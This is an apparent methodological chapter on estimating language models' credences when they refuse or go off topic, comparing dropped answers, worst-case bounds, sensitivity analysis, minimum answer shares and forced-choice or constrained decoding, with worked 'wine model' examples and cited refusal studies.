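Refusal rates can vary widely by topic. In *Framing the Narrative* (2026), which gives models short biographies of the user, Claude Haiku 5.5 refused 72 per cent of prompts about abortion, 4.5 per cent of those about Gaza and 2.5 per cent of those about Ukraine. If a researcher pools answers across topics, these differences distort the average, because the topics that the model avoids count for less. They don't bias the ratio for any one question, because each question has its own bias factor.

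How often a model refuses can also depend on the user's political views. For *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants*, Timoneda (2026) ran 7,500 scripted conversations with six systems. In each, the user revealed a randomly assigned political view, asked a question and pressed twice for a direct answer. He counted a reply as a refusal if the system gave no view of its own, even if it described both sides at length. On abortion, Claude Opus 4.8 took a position in 35 per cent of its replies to strongly conservative users and in about 3 per cent of its other replies. Strongly conservative users received 48 of the 65 replies in which it took a position, so its average position mostly reflects what it tells that group.

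In *Framing the Narrative*, Claude Haiku 5.5 declined the same questions more often when the user's biography suggested they were conservative, so it would be a mistake to conclude that Anthropic's models answer conservatives more often. Timoneda found that GPT-5.5, DeepSeek V4 Flash and Mistral Small 3.2 also refused conservatives more often on abortion, while Grok 4.3 showed no difference. A pattern found in one model, or in one kind of conversation, may not hold in another.

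Refusals can also depend on whom the question is about. In *Refusal Is Not Scored*, Kashif, Sadek and colleagues (2026) asked three small models questions such as how they would feel about renting a room to someone with a mental health condition. Llama 3.1 8B refused 43 of 60 prompts about North Koreans and 20 of 60 about Americans, while the other two models never refused. Dropping the refusals leaves 17 replies about North Koreans and 40 about Americans. When Kashif and colleagues included the refusals and scored them for bias like any other reply, several scoring methods rated most of them as unbiased, and the group that Llama refused more often looked better treated.

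Arnold and colleagues varied how they described the informant and drew the chips and reports at random. At high reasoning effort, GPT-5.6 Luna declined to judge 46 per cent of informants described as Black and 9 per cent of those described as white. When it did judge, it trusted the Black informants slightly more (0.85 against 0.81), so looking only at the judged cases would hide the difference in refusals. Averaging over all the cases can hide it too. Luna declined to judge a Black male professor 27 per cent of the time and a white one 10 per cent, but the average was 0.77 for both.

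The way a user raises a subject can prevent most refusals. *Measuring Opinion Bias and Sycophancy via LLM-based Persuasion* (2026) found that Llama 4 Maverick refused in 29.8 per cent of conversations in which the user asked directly for its opinion, but in no more than 1 per cent of those in which the user argued for a view. It was also inconsistent, refusing all three kinds of user on only 3 of the 38 topics. *Replicating Human Motivated Reasoning Studies with LLMs* (2026) found that missing answers varied more with the study and the experimental condition than with the model family. A difference in the average between conditions may therefore come from a change in which answers are missing.

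None of this shows whether r_A and r_D differ for a given question. A model might refuse nine in ten questions about abortion and still withhold "yes" and "no" at the same rate. A researcher would need to know the withheld answers to measure the two rates directly.

*Poli-Bias* (2026) compares two versions of the same prompt about an international conflict. Qwen3.5-122B fully refused 22.2 per cent of the main prompts, and in 18.0 per cent of pairs it refused only one version. For GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 21.1 and 3.8 per cent. Models with similar refusal rates can therefore differ greatly in how evenly they refuse the two versions. However, the study compares different prompts rather than different answers to one prompt, and some of the refusals of only one version may be due to chance.

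Other results suggest that what a model would answer sometimes has little influence on whether it answers. In Arnold and colleagues' study, the urns, the chips and the other features of the task explained only 1.7 per cent of the variation in whether models declined to judge an informant, after controlling for the description. In *Delving Into the Psychology of Machines* (2025), five models filled in a questionnaire about learning and left between 14 and 35 per cent of the data missing. The study classed the gaps as missing completely at random, partly because they varied with an item's position in the questionnaire, which was unrelated to the answers. If that is correct, even the model with 35 per cent missing would give unbiased averages. However, models have little reason to avoid particular answers about study habits, and questions about health or politics may well be different.

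### Comparing models and versions

These differences are especially troublesome when a researcher compares models. Suppose a developer retrains the wine model to refuse less, so that it withholds 20 per cent of its assents instead of 60, and still withholds 10 per cent of its dissents. Its credence that wine is harmful stays at 0.8, but the assent probability doubles from 0.32 to 0.64 and the ratio rises from 0.64 to 0.78. Both changes make the new version look more convinced than the old one.

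Refusal rates differ between versions and sometimes change without a new one. Dai, Lurie and colleagues (2025), in *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues*, asked models every two weeks to repeat the same Wikipedia texts on 421 social issues. GPT-4.1 refused 3.9 per cent of the texts and GPT-5 refused 1.2 per cent. In August 2025, GPT-4.1 began to refuse many more texts related to Israel, and in early September GPT-5 began to refuse texts about medication abortion. OpenAI had announced neither change. The texts stayed the same, so the changes must have come from the systems, though repeating a text is different from stating an opinion.

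A model's refusal rate can depend as much on its settings as on its version. Arnold and colleagues found that Claude Sonnet 5 declined to judge 8 per cent of informants at low reasoning effort and 23 per cent at high effort, while Claude Opus 5 never declined at either level. GPT-5.6 Terra, from the same family as Luna, declined to judge white informants more often than Black ones. Comparing these models' average trust would therefore mean comparing different selections of cases.

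Scoring refusals at the midpoint, as some researchers do to avoid dropping them, makes very different models look alike. Suppose one model has a credence of 0.8 in p and another has 0.2, and each refuses 90 per cent of the time. Scoring every refusal as 0.5 gives 0.53 and 0.47. Timoneda shows this happening with two releases of Grok. On a scale from 0 (abortion should be illegal in all cases) to 10 (legal in all cases), Grok 3 averaged 5.10 and Grok 4.3 averaged 4.72 with refusals scored at 5. But when they took a position with strongly liberal users, Grok 3 averaged 9.2 and Grok 4.3 averaged between 3.9 and 4.7. The earlier conversations were not part of the preregistered study, and the later figures rest on the minority of replies that took a position, so they may have their own selection bias.

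Refusal rates published in one study can't simply be used to correct for this bias in another, because studies may count refusals differently. *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training* (2026) reports that Grok 4.3 refused 10 per cent of a set of political requests, whereas in Timoneda's study it refused 85 per cent of the time on abortion. The first figure counts replies in which the model declined to help, and the second also counts balanced accounts that end without a verdict. Even under a fixed definition, refusals can be miscounted. Kashif and colleagues found that a search for "can't" missed 20 of Llama's refusals because they contained a curly apostrophe. In one set of questions, this error made Llama seem to refuse prompts about North Koreans 1.15 times as often as prompts about Americans, and the corrected figure was 1.76.

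Another option is to compare models only on questions that all of them answer. *People Are Not Just Their Countries* excludes questions that any model refused completely. But this removes the questions about political position and sexual harassment, where the models may disagree most. It also doesn't make the remaining ratios comparable, because two models that each answer a question only some of the time can withhold different answers.

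## Correcting the estimate from the replies already collected

A researcher who has finished collecting replies can still correct for refusals and off-topic text, but every correction needs an assumption about the answers the model withheld. Let s be the share of non-answers that took the place of an assent. If we again treat the credence c as the probability that the model would assent if it always answered, then

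c = a + s(1 − a − d)

because the model gave some of its assents, a, and withheld the others. In the wine example, c = 0.32 + 0.50s. If the true credence is 0.8, assents account for 0.48 of the 0.50 that the model withheld, so s is 0.96. The researcher doesn't know this, and the methods below differ mainly in what they assume about s.

### Dropping non-answers or filling them in

The simplest correction is to drop the non-answers and use the assent ratio, 0.64. The preregistered study *Can LLM-Simulated Respondents Pre-Test Survey Questions?* (2026) does this with simulated survey answers. It excludes replies that don't match an answer option and calculates each question's mean from the rest, without filling in values for the excluded replies.

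Dropping the non-answers gives the same result as replacing each one with 0.64, so it also relies on an assumption. The result is correct only if the withheld answers would have divided in the same way as the answers the model gave. In *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined*, the economist Charles Manski (2026) considers assumptions of this kind rarely credible unless the researcher controls which data are missing, as in an ideal randomised experiment. Here the researcher can control what the model is asked but not which answers it withholds.

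Another option is to count each non-answer as half an assent, which sets s to 0.5. The wine model's estimate is then 0.57, further from the true credence of 0.8 than 0.64. Because the model has four times as many assents as dissents to withhold, the withheld answers would divide evenly only if it withheld dissents at four times the rate of assents. Counting non-answers as halves fails even when refusals are unrelated to the answer. If the model withholds half of its assents and half of its dissents, dropping the non-answers gives the correct 0.80, while counting them as halves gives 0.65.

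Scherrer and colleagues combined the two methods in their survey of moral beliefs. They excluded invalid replies, but if a model gave no valid reply to one form of a question, they recorded 0.5 for that form to keep it in the average. Suppose a model chooses the first action 90 per cent of the time with four of the six forms and refuses to answer the other two. Its average is (4 × 0.9 + 2 × 0.5) / 6 = 0.77, although it averaged 0.9 on the forms it answered.

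If the model refused all six forms, its average would be 0.5, the same as for a model that chose each action half the time. It would also get the highest possible score for uncertainty within each form and a perfect score for consistency between forms. A model that chooses at random appears at the same point on Scherrer and colleagues' chart. High uncertainty that stays the same across forms would otherwise be good evidence of a middling credence, but under this rule a model that always refuses gets the same scores.

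The rule also makes a form's estimate jump from 0.5 with no valid replies to either 0 or 1 with a single valid reply. Suppose a model gives a valid reply 2 per cent of the time and the researcher collects ten replies for each form, as Scherrer and colleagues did for the hard scenarios. About 82 per cent of the forms will have no valid reply, so the average estimate will be about 0.55 even if the assent ratio is 0.80.

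The rule probably had little effect on most of their results, because they told the models not to refuse, and for most models only about 1 per cent of replies were invalid. But GPT-3.5 Turbo and Google's text-bison-001 had relatively high refusal rates in the hard scenarios. Both models otherwise showed clear preferences in those scenarios, so any values of one half would have made them look less decided than their answers suggested.

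### Worst-case bounds

Instead of choosing one value for s, a researcher can allow for all of them. If none of the non-answers replaced an assent, s = 0 and the credence is a. If all of them did, s = 1 and the credence is a + (1 − a − d), which equals 1 − d. Therefore

a ≤ c ≤ 1 − d

The wine model's credence must be between 0.32 and 0.82. The width of this interval, (1 − d) − a = 1 − a − d, is the share of non-answers.

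These are called worst-case bounds. Manski, who began the formal analysis of such bounds in 1989, derives them from the law of total probability, which splits the probability of an outcome into a part from the observed cases and a part from the missing cases. We know from the data how many cases are missing but not their outcomes, so without assumptions the probability of the outcome among them could be anything from 0 to 1. According to *Microeconometrics with Partial Identification* (2020), the result is the widest range of values consistent with the data.

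The bounds are also sharp, meaning that no narrower interval follows from the data alone. *AI-Generated Measurements for Identification and Inference with Missing Data* (2026) gives the corresponding result for the average of answers on a scale from 1 to M, where the interval's width is M − 1 times the missing share. If a model rates its agreement from 1 to 5 and refuses half the time, the interval for its average rating is two points wide.

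Collecting more replies to the same question makes the estimates of the bounds more precise but doesn't bring the bounds themselves closer together. With 200 replies from the wine model, the standard errors of a and d are about 0.033 and 0.027. Extending each end of the interval by two standard errors gives a range from 0.25 to 0.87. Unlimited replies would remove the need for that extension, but the interval would still run from 0.32 to 0.82.

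The usual objection is that the bounds are too wide to be useful. The statistician William Cochran considered using such bounds for surveys in 1953 but, according to the textbook *A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023), abandoned them because the results were often very conservative. It also seems unrealistic that everyone who didn't answer a survey would have given the same answer.

This is less unrealistic for a language model, because developers may train it to avoid one particular answer. In the wine example, 96 per cent of the withheld answers are assents, and the true credence is only 0.02 below the upper bound. The interval is wide because the model gave no answer half the time. Manski replies to critics that researchers should accept wide bounds when the data and credible assumptions support nothing narrower. He calls the temptation to report narrower ones the lure of "incredible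 certitude".

Even wide bounds can sometimes show whether a model leans towards p or against it. It leans towards p if a is above 0.5 and against p if d is above 0.5, whatever answers it withheld. The wine model meets neither condition, so the totals don't show which way it leans.

Bounds also help when comparing two versions of a model. When the developer retrained the wine model to refuse less, its assent ratio rose although its credence stayed the same. The old version's bounds are 0.32 and 0.82, and the new version's are 0.64 and 0.82. Since the intervals overlap, the replies are no reason to conclude that the credence changed.

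The same method works for text that the model hasn't generated. *Credal Large Language Models for Semantic Commitment under Uncertainty* calculates the highest probability each answer could have by adding all the probability of the replies its search hasn't explored. Stopping the search early can therefore make the system more cautious but never more confident.

Worst-case bounds don't protect against every error, because they assume the model's answers are sincere. If the wine model sometimes says "no" when it would sincerely say "yes", its credence could be above 0.82. Chen, Rambachan and Tamer (2026), in *Partial Identification from LLM Prompts*, study the related problem of models making mistakes when researchers use them to classify items. They find that if the mistakes can depend on one another in any way, the true share of items in a class could be anything from 0 to 1, given only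 the repeated answers. Narrower bounds require outside information about how accurate the answers are. For a credence, this means that asking the same question repeatedly can't show whether the answers are sincere.

### Narrowing the bounds

Some reasons for a missing answer are more likely than others to be related to what the answer would have been. Jiang and Ding (2016), in *Using Missing Types to Improve Partial Identification*, use such differences to estimate how common HIV was in rural Malawi. Some people's test results were missing because they refused or were in hospital, which may well be related to having HIV. Other results were missing because people had moved away, which Jiang and Ding consider unrelated. They treated the two groups differently and, because HIV infection is permanent, filled some gaps using other rounds of the survey. Together, these steps made the bounds on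 the HIV rate more than 50 per cent narrower.

For a language model, off-topic text is the most natural counterpart to moving away. Let u be the total probability of non-answers that are unrelated to the answer they replaced. Jiang and Ding's first theorem implies that the researcher can drop these and apply the worst-case bounds to the rest:

a / (1 − u) ≤ c ≤ (1 − d − u) / (1 − u)

Suppose the wine model refuses with probability 0.45 and goes off topic with probability 0.05. The bounds become 0.32 / 0.95 = 0.34 and 0.77 / 0.95 = 0.81, which is only a small improvement because most of the non-answers are refusals.

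Treating more of the non-answers as unrelated to the outcome narrows the bounds, but they may then exclude the true credence. With u = 0.25 the bounds are 0.43 and 0.76, which exclude it. With u = 0.50 they meet at 0.64, the assent ratio. Since it is often unclear which kinds of missing data are unrelated to the outcome, Jiang and Ding recommend adding kinds to the unrelated group one at a time and reporting how the bounds change. For a model, one could start with off-topic text, then add replies cut off by the length limit, and add refusals last.

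Different wordings of the question can also narrow the bounds. In an example from Manski, three doctors' records put their patients' probability of survival between 0.4 and 0.7, 0.2 and 0.6, and 0.5 and 1. If the true probability is the same for all three groups of patients, it must lie in all three intervals, so it is between 0.5 and 0.6. The narrowest interval doesn't affect this result, because the other two determine both ends.

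Suppose a second wording of the wine question gives bounds of 0.55 and 0.90. If the credence is the same under both wordings, it must be between 0.55 and 0.82. This assumes that the wording affects how often the model answers but not which answer it would give, which is doubtful when models are sensitive to wording. If the intervals don't overlap, either the assumption is false or sampling error explains the gap. Overlap doesn't show that the assumption is true.

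### Sensitivity analysis

A sensitivity analysis calculates how the estimate changes as an assumption changes. Here the natural quantity to vary is the bias factor from the previous section:

k = (1 − r_A) / (1 − r_D)

If k = 1/2, for example, the model gives assents half as readily as dissents. To correct for the bias, the researcher divides the observed odds by k. In terms of probabilities,

c = a / (a + kd)

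The wine model's results for several values of k are:

| k | Assents withheld | Dissents withheld | Credence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4/9 | 60% | 10% | 0.80 |
| 1/2 | 59% | 18% | 0.78 |
| 1 | 50% | 50% | 0.64 |
| 2 | 32% | 66% | 0.47 |

If the researcher assumes that k is between 1/2 and 2, the estimated credence is between 0.47 and 0.78. This interval is narrower than the worst-case one, but it just excludes the true value of 0.8 because the true k is 4/9, slightly below the assumed range. Nothing in the replies supports that range, even though it may seem generous.

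The observed shares do rule out some values of k. As *AI-Generated Measurements for Identification and Inference with Missing Data* notes for the general case, the only constraint is that the implied probabilities of the outcomes must sum to 1. Here that means

a / (1 − r_A) + d / (1 − r_D) = 1

The smallest possible k occurs when the model withholds no dissents, and the largest when it withholds no assents. Solving the equation in these two cases gives

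a / (1 − d) ≤ k ≤ (1 − a) / d

For the wine model, k must be between 0.32 / 0.82 = 0.39 and 0.68 / 0.18 = 3.78. These values give credences of 0.82 and 0.32, so allowing every possible k reproduces the worst-case bounds. If the researcher widens the range of k to between 1/3 and 3, values below 0.39 are still impossible, and the credence is between 0.37 and 0.82. That range includes the true credence but is almost as wide as the worst-case interval. Manski's general principle, the "Law of Decreasing Credibility", is that stronger assumptions make an inference less credible.

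The limits on k depend heavily on how often the model answers. If a = 0.60 and d = 0.35, k can only be between 0.92 and 1.14, so a range from 1/2 to 2 would consist mostly of impossible values. But if the wine model answered only a tenth of the time, with the same ratio of 0.64, k could be anything from 0.07 to 26. A range from 1/2 to 2 would still give credences between 0.47 and 0.78, because the calculation uses only the odds. Researchers should therefore consider a wider range for models that refuse more often.

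An assumption about the direction of the bias can be easier to defend than one about its size. Suppose the developer has said that it trained the model not to alarm people about their health. The researcher might then assume that the model withholds assents at least as readily as dissents, so that k is at most 1. The credence must then be between 0.64 and 0.82. This interval is narrower than the one for k between 1/2 and 2, and it includes the true value. But if the training instead made the model reluctant to call any drinking safe, the assumption would be wrong and the true credence could be below 0.64.

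A researcher can also find the value of k that would overturn a conclusion, instead of choosing a range. The wine model leans towards p as long as k is below a / d = 1.78. Someone who doubts this would have to argue that the model gives assents at least 1.78 times as readily as dissents, which is hard to believe if all the evidence suggests that it avoids bad news.

### A minimum answer share

If a model answers too rarely, the researcher shouldn't give a single number. Santurkar and colleagues made an early check of this kind in their 2023 study of survey opinions. They added up the probability that each of their nine models gave to the answer options, excluding "Refused", to be sure that the opinions they calculated weren't "just noise". The total varied between models, but it generally averaged at least 30 per cent and was notably high for models trained with human feedback.

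They considered this reasonable, but it wasn't a rule for excluding questions. A model can average 30 per cent over a survey while giving the options only 2 per cent on some questions. Small totals caused a further difficulty because the companies' interfaces returned only the most likely tokens. If an option was missing from the list, Santurkar and colleagues gave it either the lowest listed probability or the total unlisted probability, whichever was smaller. This is the highest probability it could have had. Suppose "Yes" has a probability of 0.02, "No" is missing, and the lowest listed probability is 0.01. The ratio comes out as 0.02 / 0.03 = 0.67, but the true value could be anywhere from 0.67 to 1.

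Later studies set very different minimums for the share of valid replies. *People Are Not Just Their Countries* accepted any share above zero. *Can LLM-Simulated Respondents Pre-Test Survey Questions?* required at least 10 per cent of the replies to each question to be valid, for both people and simulated respondents, and every question met that minimum. *The Shared Latent Structure of LLM Psychometric Responses* (2026) kept a model's answers to a questionnaire only if it had answered every item. Fewer than 5 per cent of all responses were missing, but for one questionnaire only two of the 50 models had complete answers.

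None of these minimums suits an estimate of credence very well. The strictest discards much usable data, while a minimum of 10 per cent allows worst-case bounds that are 0.90 apart. It seems better to decide how wide an interval is acceptable and set the minimum from that. For example, the bounds stay within 0.20 of each other only if the model answers at least 80 per cent of the time.

If a single cutoff is necessary, one half is a natural choice. When a model answers less than half the time, a and d are both below 0.5, so the worst-case bounds always include 0.5, and a researcher can't tell from the replies alone which way the model leans. Below this cutoff, a researcher should report only the bounds unless they have outside evidence about k. The wine model answers exactly half the time, so it is at the cutoff.

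The ratio can be inaccurate even for questions that pass the cutoff, because a few content-dependent refusals can distort it. Questions below the cutoff should stay in the results, with their bounds reported instead of a single number.

If the model never answers a form of the question, using the same approach to bound that form's value between 0 and 1 would be better than recording 0.5. In the example with six forms, four have a value of 0.9 and two are unknown, so the average must be between 3.6 / 6 = 0.60 and 5.6 / 6 = 0.93.

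### Choosing a method and reporting the result

The table compares the methods on the wine model, whose true credence is 0.8.

| Method | Assumption | Result | Suitable use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drop non-answers | The model withholds assents and dissents equally often | 0.64 | Non-answers are mostly off-topic text |
| Fill in one half | Half of the withheld answers are assents | 0.57 | Replies that express an even split, but not refusals |
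| Worst-case bounds | None about which answers the model withholds | 0.32 to 0.82 | Every report |
| Bounds after dropping off-topic text | Off-topic text replaces both answers equally often | 0.34 to 0.81 | Off-topic text is common |
| Sensitivity analysis, k from 1/2 to 2 | The model gives neither answer more than twice as readily as the other | 0.47 to 0.78 | Outside evidence supports the range |
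| Sensitivity analysis, k at most 1 | The model withholds assents at least as readily as dissents | 0.64 to 0.82 | The direction of the bias is known |

Readers can apply any of these methods if the researcher reports both a and d. The assent ratio alone isn't enough, because it doesn't show how often the model answered. If hedges contributed to a and d, the report should give their total probability, the values assigned to them and the estimate without them.

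A study should give separate figures for each kind of non-answer, by model and question. *Social Bias or Social Desirability?* (2026) gives the share of invalid responses for every model and task. Base models produced many more invalid responses than instruction-tuned models. But the largest model, Llama-70B, had the most in both its base and tuned versions, so a larger model won't necessarily answer more reliably.

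Some replies contain both refusal language and an answer. *When Visual Evidence Is Insufficient* (2026), which asks models questions that an image can't answer, labels each reply as an attempted answer or one of three kinds of refusal, and separately marks replies that contain both. The study also counts how many questions move from an answer to a refusal, or the other way, when the instructions change. This count is useful because many such changes can cancel out and leave the refusal rate the same.

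Kashif and colleagues likewise recommend reporting the refusal rate for each group studied before filtering, and counting answers that follow a disclaimer as a third category. In their questions about mental health, Gemma and Mistral, the two models that never refused, began 10 of 120 replies about Americans with a disclaimer and only 1 of 120 about North Koreans. Llama refused more often when asked about North Koreans than about Americans, so combining disclaimers with refusals would have obscured both patterns.

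Counting answers with a disclaimer separately may also give a hint about k. If the wine model said "yes" much more often after a disclaimer than in its direct answers, it would seem to be more cautious when inclined to say "yes", and it might also refuse more often then. This is weak evidence, since a model that answers after a disclaimer may differ from one that refuses, but it requires no new replies.

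A report on the wine model could therefore read: "We sampled 200 replies to one wording at a temperature of 1. The proportions were 0.32 assent, 0.18 dissent, 0 hedges, 0.45 refusals and 0.05 off-topic text. The assent ratio was 0.64, and the worst-case bounds were 0.32 and 0.82."

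## Changing the prompt or the decoding so that the model answers

A researcher can ask again in a way that makes it harder for the model to refuse or go off topic, instead of correcting for non-answers afterwards. If the wine model answered every time, a and d would sum to 1 and the worst-case bounds would meet. But asking again helps only if the model gives the answers it had been withholding, without changing the answers it already gave.

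Three of the four common methods change the prompt, and the last changes the decoding, the procedure that turns the model's probabilities into text.

| Method | Example | What the researcher then measures |
|---|---|---|
| Ask for one word | "Answer only yes or no." | The assent ratio for a longer prompt |
| List the options | "Choose A (yes) or B (no)." | How often the model picks each option, including any bias towards a letter or position |
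| Add a "no answer" option | "… or C (I choose not to answer)." | The assent ratio for a longer prompt, and how often the model declines when the prompt offers that choice |
| Restrict the tokens | The program blocks everything except "Yes" and "No" | The share of "yes" among the permitted replies to the original prompt |

An instruction to answer in one word is part of the prompt, so the result measures the model's response to the question and the instruction together. The wording of the instruction can matter too. In Wang and colleagues' survey, the answers changed when the prompt included an example meant only to show the format.

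Listing the options makes replies easy to sort, but the estimate can then depend on the options' order and labels. Ahnert, Haensch and colleagues (2025), in *Survey Response Generation*, had ten open-weight models predict how people with given characteristics had answered political surveys. They reversed the order of the options, replaced the words with letters, and measured how well the predictions agreed, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. For models with 32 to 70 billion parameters, agreement was 0.27 when the researchers used first-token probabilities, 0.74 when the model had to write one of the listed options in a fixed format, and 0.76 when it answered freely and then classified its own answer. Predicting other people's answers is a different task from stating a view, but the result is a good reason to try more than one order and set of labels.

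Giving the model an explicit option not to answer mainly makes non-answers easier to count. In *Think Again!* (2025), for example, the model must reply with a single letter and select a designated option if it refuses. One sample question offers both "Unsure" and "No opinion", so the model can express uncertainty without declining to give a view.

A middle option such as "maybe" is a poor substitute for an option to decline. *Are LLMs (Really) Ideological?* (2025) cites research on human respondents in which the meaning of a middle category was ambiguous. Such a category improved questions on which many people were truly neutral, but made questions on polarising topics less valid. The paper therefore let models refuse but gave them no middle category. However, a "no answer" option can attract replies that would otherwise have been answers, as "Unknown" did in Ling and colleagues' logic problems.

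### Does forcing an answer change the odds?

Hofweber and colleagues avoided forcing the model to answer because this changes either the model or the text it continues. Their measure would then apply only to models that someone had modified.

This objection has little force against restricting the choice of a single token. Blocking every token except "Yes" and "No" gives exactly the Yes-No approximation, which Hofweber and colleagues themselves recommend. Anyone who can read the two probabilities can calculate the result without modifying the model.

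For the same reason, blocking tokens can't recover withheld answers. For the wine model, the restricted estimate is 0.625, about as far from the true credence of 0.8 as before. This estimate also looks more certain than it is. Because the restricted model always answers, worst-case bounds calculated from its replies would both be 0.625.

A new prompt, by contrast, can change the odds. Suppose the researcher adds "Answer only yes or no" and the wine model now says "yes" 80 per cent of the time and "no" 20 per cent. We would expect this if the instruction made the model give the answers it had been withholding. But if the model now says "yes" 90 per cent of the time, its rate of "no" has fallen from 18 per cent, when it answered freely, to 10 per cent, so some of its answers must have changed from "no" to "yes".

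If the forced estimate falls outside the worst-case bounds from the free replies (0.32 to 0.82) by more than sampling error, the new prompt has changed answers that the model used to give. It may also have changed some if the estimate falls within the bounds.

Small changes to a prompt can change a model's answers. In *Measuring Political Stance and Consistency in Large Language Models* (2026), every model changed its stance on at least one political topic when the researchers paraphrased the question, and a Mistral model reversed its stance in 11 cases. In *A Detailed Factor Analysis for the Political Compass Test*, Kamal, Prakash and colleagues (2025) found that prompt phrasing significantly affected models' scores on a political questionnaire, while changing the standard generation settings had very little effect.

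*Framing the Narrative* compared pairs of questions that differed only in politically loaded terms, such as "undocumented migrants" and "illegal immigrants". Changing the terms reversed which side the model supported in 16.9 per cent of pairs for seven open-weight models and 4.2 per cent for three closed ones. An instruction to answer in one word is less loaded than these terms, so it may well have a smaller effect, but we can't assume that it has none.

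### Why restricting tokens fails for longer replies

Restricting tokens one at a time can badly distort the estimate if a permitted reply has more than one token. Suppose a researcher permits only "I agree" and "No". The model gives "I" a probability of 0.90 as its first token and "No" 0.10. After "I", it gives "cannot" 0.98 and "agree" 0.02.

Suppose a model starts its reply with "I" with probability 0.90 and with "No" with probability 0.10. After "I", it says "agree" with probability 0.02 and otherwise "cannot", which begins a refusal. If the model replies freely, it says "I agree" with probability 0.90 × 0.02 = 0.018. Assuming that it stops after "No", the assent ratio is 0.018 / (0.018 + 0.10) = 0.15. Now suppose a program permits only the replies "I agree" and "No", and blocks all other tokens at each step. Both "I" and "No" can begin a permitted reply, so the program blocks neither,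 and the model still picks "I" 90 per cent of the time. The program then blocks "cannot", which leaves only "agree". The model therefore says "I agree" 90 per cent of the time, although when it replies freely it refuses 88 per cent of the time and usually says "No" when it does answer.

The mistake is to ignore how likely each opening is to lead to a permitted reply. To keep the model's own odds, the program would have to choose the next token t with probability

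P(t) × V(t) / (the sum of P × V over all tokens)

where V(t) is the probability that a reply continuing with t will turn out to be a permitted one. In the example, V is 0.02 for "I" and 1 for "No", which gives the correct result of 0.15. Blocking tokens step by step treats V as 1 for every token that could possibly lead to a permitted reply.

This problem also arises in grammar-constrained decoding, which forces a model's output to follow the rules of a programming language or data format. According to *Constrained Sampling for Language Models Should Be Easy* (2025), Park and colleagues showed that the method doesn't preserve the model's distribution and called the missing factor, V, "expected future grammaticality".

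*The Parser Already Knows* (Özgü, Wu and colleagues, 2026) gives a simple example, adapted from Park and colleagues. A model produces strings of five digits, each 0 or 1 with equal probability, and the rules permit only 00000 and strings that begin with 1. These 17 strings are equally likely, so each should have a probability of 1/17. But blocking forbidden digits step by step gives 00000 a probability of 1/2, because the model picks 0 as the first digit half the time and the blocking then forces every later digit to be 0.

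Özgü and colleagues correct for this by training a small model to estimate V from 1,000 free completions for each set of rules. On average across their tests, this reduced a standard measure of the distortion by a factor of four to five. *GrammarRL* (2026) points out that calculating the right distribution exactly is generally impractical because it requires the total probability of all valid continuations.

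A researcher who wants a credence rarely needs such a correction. If there are a dozen permitted replies, the researcher can calculate the probability of each complete reply and divide it by their total. If the list is too long for that, the researcher can sample freely and discard the forbidden replies, which also gives the correct odds. When every assent and dissent is permitted and nothing else is, both methods give the assent ratio. Restricting the output correctly is therefore another way to calculate that ratio, and it has the same bias when refusals depend on content.

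The distortion is especially likely in this setting because refusals and answers often begin with the same word. The wine model gives "Yes" 0.25, "No" 0.15 and "I" 0.40 as its first token. Suppose the researcher permits "Yes", "No" and "I agree", and "agree" has a probability of only 0.01 after "I". The correct share of assent is 0.254 / 0.404 = 0.63. Step-by-step blocking gives (0.25 + 0.40) / 0.80 = 0.81, because all the probability of "I" goes to "I agree". If the researcher had permitted "I disagree" instead, the result would be 0.25 / 0.80 = 0.31. It is therefore safest to permit only single-token replies.

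A fixed data format causes a different problem. Ahnert and colleagues, for instance, made models put their choice inside a short piece of computer code with the label "answer_option". Every permitted reply begins with the same characters, so forcing those characters doesn't favour any option. But they affect what follows in the same way as a longer prompt would. The model continues a text that it might almost never have begun by itself, and its odds of "yes" to "no" may be different there. Forcing the opening words "My answer is" has a similar effect.

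### Forced and free answers to opinion questions

*Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?* (Röttger, Hofmann and colleagues, 2024) is an early and detailed comparison of forced and free answers. It uses the Political Compass Test, a questionnaire with 62 propositions such as "the freer the market, the freer the people". Respondents choose from four answers, ranging from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree", with no neutral option. Ten of 12 earlier studies that gave the test to language models used prompts meant to make the model choose one of the four.

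Röttger and colleagues first gave ten models the propositions and the four options without telling them to choose one. Three GPT models and Zephyr, a small open model, gave no valid answers. Llama 2 7B gave valid answers to 6.5 per cent of the propositions, and the most compliant model, a version of Mistral 7B, did so for only 75.8 per cent.

Two of the researchers then read 100 of the invalid replies. In 95, the model stressed that it couldn't express an opinion, but only 6 were outright refusals. In 63 the model argued for both sides, and in 22 it argued for one side. Some of those 22 would probably count as hedges or even answers under the coding scheme described earlier. Reading the full replies may therefore reveal something about a model's attitude without forcing it to choose.

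The researchers also tried four increasingly forceful instructions to choose. The two GPT-3.5 models then gave valid answers at least 80.6 per cent of the time, while the two GPT-4 models still gave few or none. The Llama 2 models stopped complying when the instructions became more forceful. These models are now old, so the rates are weak evidence about current ones.

Röttger and colleagues compared the forced multiple-choice answers of GPT-3.5 and Mistral 7B with opinions that the models wrote as free text, for example in a blog post. They used ten versions of each kind of prompt. On 19 of the 62 propositions, GPT-3.5 agreed with the proposition under most of the multiple-choice prompts but disagreed under most of the free-text prompts. Mistral 7B did the same on 23. Neither model changed in the opposite direction on any proposition.

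The comparison shows that a change of format can turn apparent assent into dissent, which is a much larger effect than a slight shift in the ratio. It doesn't show how the odds changed, because the temperature was 0. The free text also may not show what the models really believed, because the free-text prompts included an instruction to take a clear stance, and a blog post is a different kind of text from an answer to a question.

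All the changes were from agreement to disagreement, which suggests a tendency to agree in the multiple-choice format. Dentella and colleagues, cited in *Framing the Narrative*, also documented a tendency towards affirmative answers in language models. Röttger and colleagues mention a study in which GPT-3.5 appeared more centrist when the researchers negated the test's propositions, as one would expect if the model tends to agree with a proposition however it is worded.

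Asking the negated question can help to correct for such a tendency. Suppose the forced format multiplies the odds of "yes" by the same factor g for p and for not-p, and that the model's credences are coherent. If the odds of p are o, the forced odds are g × o for p and g / o for not-p. Dividing the first by the second gives o², so

o = √(forced odds of p / forced odds of not-p)

If the wine model answers "yes" to p 90 per cent of the time and to not-p 36 per cent of the time, the odds are 9 and 0.5625. Their quotient is 16, so o is its square root, 4, and the credence is 0.8. This correction assumes coherence, so a researcher can't use the corrected numbers to test whether the model is coherent.

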